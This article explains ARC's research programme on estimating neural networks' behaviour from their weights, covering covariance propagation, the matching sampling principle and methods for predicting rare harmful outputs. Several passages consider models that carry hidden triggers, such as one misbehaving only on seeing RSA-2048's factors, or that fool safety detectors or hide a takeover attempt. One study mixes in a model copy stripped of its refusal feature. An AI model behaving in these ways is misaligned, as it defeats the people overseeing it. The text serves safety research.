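Real inputs, such as messages to a chatbot, raise a separate problem because researchers have only examples of them. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, proposes using the examples to estimate the input distribution, then using the network's weights to calculate its average over that distribution.

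In the simplest case, the input is a single Gaussian number with a known variance and an unknown mean. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0 and the network outputs 1 when the input exceeds 3, which has probability 0.00135. Averaging the network's outputs on T examples estimates this probability with a relative variance of about 740/T. Using the examples only to estimate the mean, then calculating the probability from it, gives about 11/T, so the second method needs about 69 times fewer examples for the same accuracy. This advantage depends on the inputs being Gaussian. If they have a different distribution, the second method keeps some error however many examples it uses.

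This plan allows sampling from the data but not from the model. ARC argues that training has optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nobody has optimised nature that way. The distinction is less clear for a chatbot, because some users write messages designed to make it fail. ARC has spent very little time on the problem.

Another option is to put a generative network in front of the model to turn random noise into realistic images or text. The combined network's inputs then follow a distribution with a simple formula. But the estimator also has to handle the generator, which is itself a trained network.

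### Covariance propagation outside ARC

Other researchers developed covariance propagation to calculate how a network's output varies when its input is noisy or its weights are uncertain. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (Wright, Nakahira and Moura, 2024) derives the covariance after an activation function as a series in the correlation between neurons. Wu and colleagues use the first term of this series.

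*Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) replaces the series with exact formulas for several activation functions, including ReLU and GELU. The formulas also cover residual layers, which add a layer's input to its output. They are exact only if the layer's input is Gaussian, so in a deep network the method still approximates each layer's output as Gaussian.

Kuang and Lin used quasi-Monte Carlo sampling to find the true mean and covariance, then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each estimated Gaussian and the Gaussian with those true values. On random networks with large variance, their method's median divergence was tens to thousands of times lower than that of common simpler methods. They also tested a variational Bayes network, in which training produces a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. On that network,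 their method's divergence was about a tenth that of a leading earlier method that also avoids sampling.

The second result is encouraging for trained networks, but the divergence depends only on means and covariances, so a method could score perfectly and still get the tail wrong. Kuang and Lin therefore also measured the Wasserstein distance, which compares the estimate with the whole true distribution.

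They also constructed a network on which their method fails. Its first neuron outputs 2 if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, so its output has mean 1 and variance 1. The second neuron fires only if it receives a number above 3, so it never fires. The method replaces the first neuron's output with a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, which gives the second neuron a 2.3 per cent chance of firing. Increasing the weight on the second neuron can make the resulting error arbitrarily large. A trained network could contain the same combination of an on-off neuron and a sharp threshold.

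Kuang and Lin prove one guarantee that does not require random weights. For smooth activation functions, halving the standard deviation of the input divides their error bound by 16, while the error of a linear approximation generally falls by a factor of 4. The bound can grow from layer to layer by an amount that depends on the weights. It applies only to averages of smooth functions, so it does not cover the probability of a yes-or-no event. It is therefore more useful for studying small disturbances around one input than for finding rare failures across all inputs.

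Fischer, René and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, applied similar methods to classification. According to Wu and colleagues, Fischer's group trained small networks on the statistics of each class of input, using data sets such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They therefore used measured statistics instead of a formula for the inputs. They also built a data set in which the classes differ only in correlations of third and higher order. A method that receives only means and covariances cannot tell those classes apart.

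### Training a network on the estimate

In a test published in May 2026, Wu and colleagues also used covariance propagation to train a student network to copy a teacher, a task called distillation. The teacher was a random ReLU network of width 16, and the student's hidden layers had width 8. Both had four hidden layers, 16 inputs and 16 outputs. The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs over standard normal inputs.

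To estimate the loss without sampling, Wu and colleagues treated the two networks as one. They stacked the hidden layers, set all weights between the teacher and the student to zero, and gave both the same input. Covariance propagation then estimated the means and covariances of the outputs. For a teacher output A and the matching student output B, the loss is

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

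Wu and colleagues trained one student for 256 steps by following the gradient of this estimate. They trained another by stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary method, which estimates the gradient from a random sample of inputs at each step. A sample of 36 inputs took about as many FLOPs as the estimate. Both students learned some of the teacher's behaviour, but training on the estimate was slightly less efficient.

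One possible reason is that the estimator has good guarantees only for random networks, and the student stops being random as it learns. Another is that covariance propagation has a systematic error, which may repeatedly push the weights in the same direction, while errors from fresh samples are independent and partly cancel over many steps. The student was also very narrow, which makes the estimator less accurate even before training.

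The test does not separate these explanations. Comparing the estimator's error on the finished student with its error on random networks of the same size would show how much training worsens the estimates. The result is still useful evidence that the estimate can guide training for a while, but two thirds of the hidden neurons in the combined network belonged to the teacher, whose weights stayed random.

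### The matching sampling principle

ARC's hope for trained networks rests on the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that it described in 2025. Let M be a type of network, θ the weights of a particular one and ε the desired accuracy. The first version of the principle states that for every M there is an estimator, and for every θ a short explanation π, such that for every ε:

1. The estimator takes no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
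2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of a single output, which is the average error of sampling with 1/ε² runs.
3. It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the answer from the network's structure.

ARC calls the explanation "advice". It can be about as long as the list of weights, and people don't need to be able to read it. In covariance propagation, for example, the advice could list a few third-order cumulants worth tracking.

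This first version has an obvious loophole, because the advice could simply contain the network's true average. ARC closes it by giving the network two inputs, a context c and a random input x. The estimator has to predict the average over x for a context drawn at random, and the advice may not depend on that context. The second condition becomes

E_c[(estimate − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].

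If the context c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, too many for the advice to list the answers. The estimator only has to be accurate on average over contexts. Requiring accuracy on every context would be too strict, since a context could encode an arbitrary program that the advice does not explain.

The principle is limited to matching sampling because some behaviour has no pattern to exploit. Suppose a network's average depends on 1,024 effectively random outputs and there is time to check 512 of them. The best estimator would do only somewhat better than sampling. ARC expects a much larger advantage on trained networks, which have more structure.

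### Reasons to believe it

ARC mainly argues that if a network's average is further from the default estimate than chance could explain, something in the network's structure must be responsible, and the advice given to the estimator can describe it. On this view, an estimator that still does worse than sampling must have received an incomplete explanation. ARC also argues that an object's structure should fit into a description no larger than the object, since anything else would be an outrageous coincidence.

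Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, appeals to the history of mathematics and physics, where people have eventually explained essentially every surprising result of a computation, well enough for calculation to agree approximately with experiment. The no-coincidence principle, named by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, is a form of the belief that such results have explanations. Machine learning is the apparent exception, because nobody can predict how often a large language model solves a type of maths problem without running it. Christiano thinks such models differ from other computations only in being more complicated.

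The conjecture has consequences that are hard to believe. Wu and colleagues point out that, if it is true, someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and each program's strategies, without having them play.

Some direct evidence exists, but it comes from problems without training. ARC reports estimators that compete with sampling for the volume shared by randomly chosen half-spaces, the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, and the permanent (a relative of the determinant) of a random matrix of +1s and −1s. The work on random MLPs is evidence of the same kind. None of these cases needs advice, so they don't test the part of the principle that matters most for trained networks.

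### Producing the advice during training

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". A training algorithm turns a random seed into weights, and an explaining algorithm turns the same seed into advice. The explaining algorithm may take at most a constant multiple of the training time. In practice it would run alongside training and record structure as it forms. If it took as long as training itself, it would double the total computation, which ARC considers a small increase if it avoids a catastrophe.

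Watching training is also ARC's answer to an objection from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except what it outputs. If a network's weights hid an algorithm in this way, nobody could efficiently recover it by studying the finished weights, but someone who had watched the training could have recorded it before it became unreadable. This answer does not help with a scrambled network whose training nobody recorded.

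Another worry is that the estimator cannot check whether its advice is true. ARC replies that a working explaining algorithm would be guaranteed to be accurate on average over training runs, so the estimator would not have to verify each explanation. Some true advice also has no short proof. For example, if training tried many random networks and kept the one with the most unusual average, the explaining algorithm could report this but could not prove it briefly. Making the advice verifiable would require multiplying the estimator's running time by the number of weights, which would make it 100 billion times slower for a model with 100 billion weights.

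Nobody knows what form the advice should take. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* suggests that it might consist of several descriptions, each longer than the one before but quicker to run. Its example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed together form a very short, complete description of AlphaZero's weights, but using that description means repeating the whole training run.

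### A network with a trained second layer

ARC's first serious attempt at a trained case uses a network with one very wide hidden layer, which ARC calls a two-layer network because it has two layers of weights. The first layer's weights are random, and the second layer's are trained. The output also passes through an activation function, so its average depends on the whole distribution of that function's input.

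Cumulant propagation may fail on large trained models, because training can make high-order cumulants as important as low-order ones. For example, suppose training makes the input to the final ReLU equal to x₁x₂, the product of two of the network's inputs. This product has mean 0 and variance 1, and its average after the ReLU is 1/π, or 0.318. A Gaussian approximation with the same mean and variance gives 0.399, which is 25 per cent too high. Making the hidden layer wider does not reduce this error.

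ARC instead approximates the number entering the final function by a polynomial in the inputs, with a table of coefficients for each degree. Its estimator receives these tables as advice. They fit within the permitted length if the matching number of samples, 1/ε², is smaller than the width of the hidden layer. ARC believes an explaining algorithm could learn the tables during training.

The remaining step is to calculate the cumulants from the tables, which requires an infinite sum. A brute-force approximation of this sum is affordable when the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input. For wide layers with a less extreme ratio to the input, ARC needs a faster way to combine the tables and to recognise terms too small to matter. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on this step but no complete solution. It was also unsure whether the finished method would be faster than sampling in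 practice.

This case has only one trained layer and Gaussian inputs, which shows how far the programme is from handling large models. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* concedes that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use structure in the weights. It adds that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be a huge red flag.

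### Why rare harmful behaviour matters

A harmful behaviour that occurs once in a million responses will probably not appear in a test of a few thousand, but it is almost certain to appear once millions of people use the model. Ordinary training can also miss rare events. If a dangerous event has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and training uses 10 million samples, there is about a 1 per cent chance that the event appears at all. If it doesn't appear, stochastic gradient descent gets no signal from it to correct the model. An estimator that gives the event a small but accurate probability would also give a gradient for reducing that probability.

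ARC describes a training scheme built on this idea. Developers make a detector that labels outputs as catastrophic or safe. They then search for a distribution of inputs that makes catastrophes as likely as possible, while training the model to make them as unlikely as possible on those inputs. Both the search and the training require estimates of the probability of catastrophe, and sampling is too slow to provide them when catastrophes are rare.

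In some cases no tester could produce the dangerous input. ARC imagines a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. Searching for inputs would not reveal this behaviour, but analysing the weights might show that the model checks for those factors.

Even a perfect estimator would depend on the detector, which a more capable model might fool. ARC hopes to flag outputs that look safe for an unusual reason, an idea it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that its author cannot explain how this would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

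A more basic objection, from a reader of Christiano's post, is that whether a model is aligned depends on people's intentions and circumstances, which the weights don't contain. Christiano addressed part of this problem when another reader asked what would keep a loss function true to its intended meaning. He said that ARC is working on precisely defined quantities for now and will move on to observable events later, and he admitted that his account of properties without a good definition is far from complete. In a separate exchange, he suggested using the estimator to calculate how likely it is that an incident would look horribly wrong if people investigated it. The estimate should rise sharply if a model attempted a takeover, unless the model could hide the attempt even from an investigation.

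### Extrapolating failure rates in a larger model

Researchers already estimate rare failures in much larger models by sampling from altered versions of them. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri studied how often Qwen 3 4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, complies with a given harmful request. They compared it with a modified copy that complies much more often because it lacks the internal feature responsible for refusals.

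Their method mixes the two models' logits each time it chooses a token:

mixed logits = α × original logits + (1 − α) × modified logits.

At α = 1 this is the original model, and at α = 0 it is the modified copy. The method then works in three steps:

1. Lower α from 0.95 in steps of 0.05, generating ten responses at each value, until at least half of them comply.
2. Raise α again from that point, generating up to 100 responses at each value, until none of them complies.
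3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to α = 1.

For example, if the rate were 10 per cent at α = 0.6 and 1 per cent at α = 0.8, the line would give 0.1 per cent for the original model.

For ground truth, Pernice and Aranguri sampled 100,000 responses from the original model for each request and had another language model judge whether each response complied. They began with 200 harmful requests and kept those that produced no compliance in 100 responses. They then tested whether each method could separate requests with at least one compliant response in 100,000 from requests with none. Their method matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses. It also beat importance sampling, which did best in Wu and Hilton's test on small transformers.

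The score was the probability that a method ranks a random request from the first group above a random request from the second. It depends only on the ranking, so dividing every estimate by ten would leave it unchanged. The result therefore doesn't show that the estimated rates are accurate. The groups are also uncertain, because a request with a true rate of 10⁻⁵ has a 37 per cent chance of producing no compliant response in 100,000 samples. Sampling at this scale would usually miss failures at one in a million, the kind that motivate the work.

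The straight line is an observed pattern, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may not hold elsewhere. The method also requires a second model in which the failure is more common. If both models contained the same hidden trigger, the failure might be equally rare in both, and mixing them would not help.

Pernice and Aranguri discuss two related studies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecast how the worst response grows more harmful as the number of different requests increases. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that this trend may mainly reflect differences between requests rather than variation in a model's responses to one request.

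All these methods get their information by running the model. They are useful at a scale where no one has demonstrated an estimate from weights, but the failure must appear in samples from that model or a related one.

### ARC's plans after August 2026

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026 and plans to spend most of the following six months on this research. He wants ARC to find explanations of a network's behaviour in training, use them to predict what it will do in new situations, and train it against those predictions. ARC is also hiring someone to automate more of its research with language models.

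He describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that a search like the one that trains a network could also explain it. He thinks this is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations automatically, extending them to models trained on real data, and answering questions that sampling cannot.

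Christiano wrote that ARC cannot yet give a full account of even the simplest networks. One commenter claimed to have explained the *AlgZoo* models already, and gave an accuracy of 0.953019 for the 432-parameter network. The code is private, so outsiders cannot check the claim. The reported accuracy also exactly matches the commenter's sampled value. An independent calculation would normally differ slightly from a sample, so the match suggests that both numbers may come from the same inputs.

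Another reader proposed chess programs as a step between tiny networks and language models. The rules of chess define the possible positions, which avoids part of the problem of unknown inputs. Christiano agreed that ARC should eventually be able to explain such a program, but he expects the explanation to be just as hard to find as one for a language model. ARC is prepared to abandon any method that scales worse than training. If the whole approach is going to fail, Christiano sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
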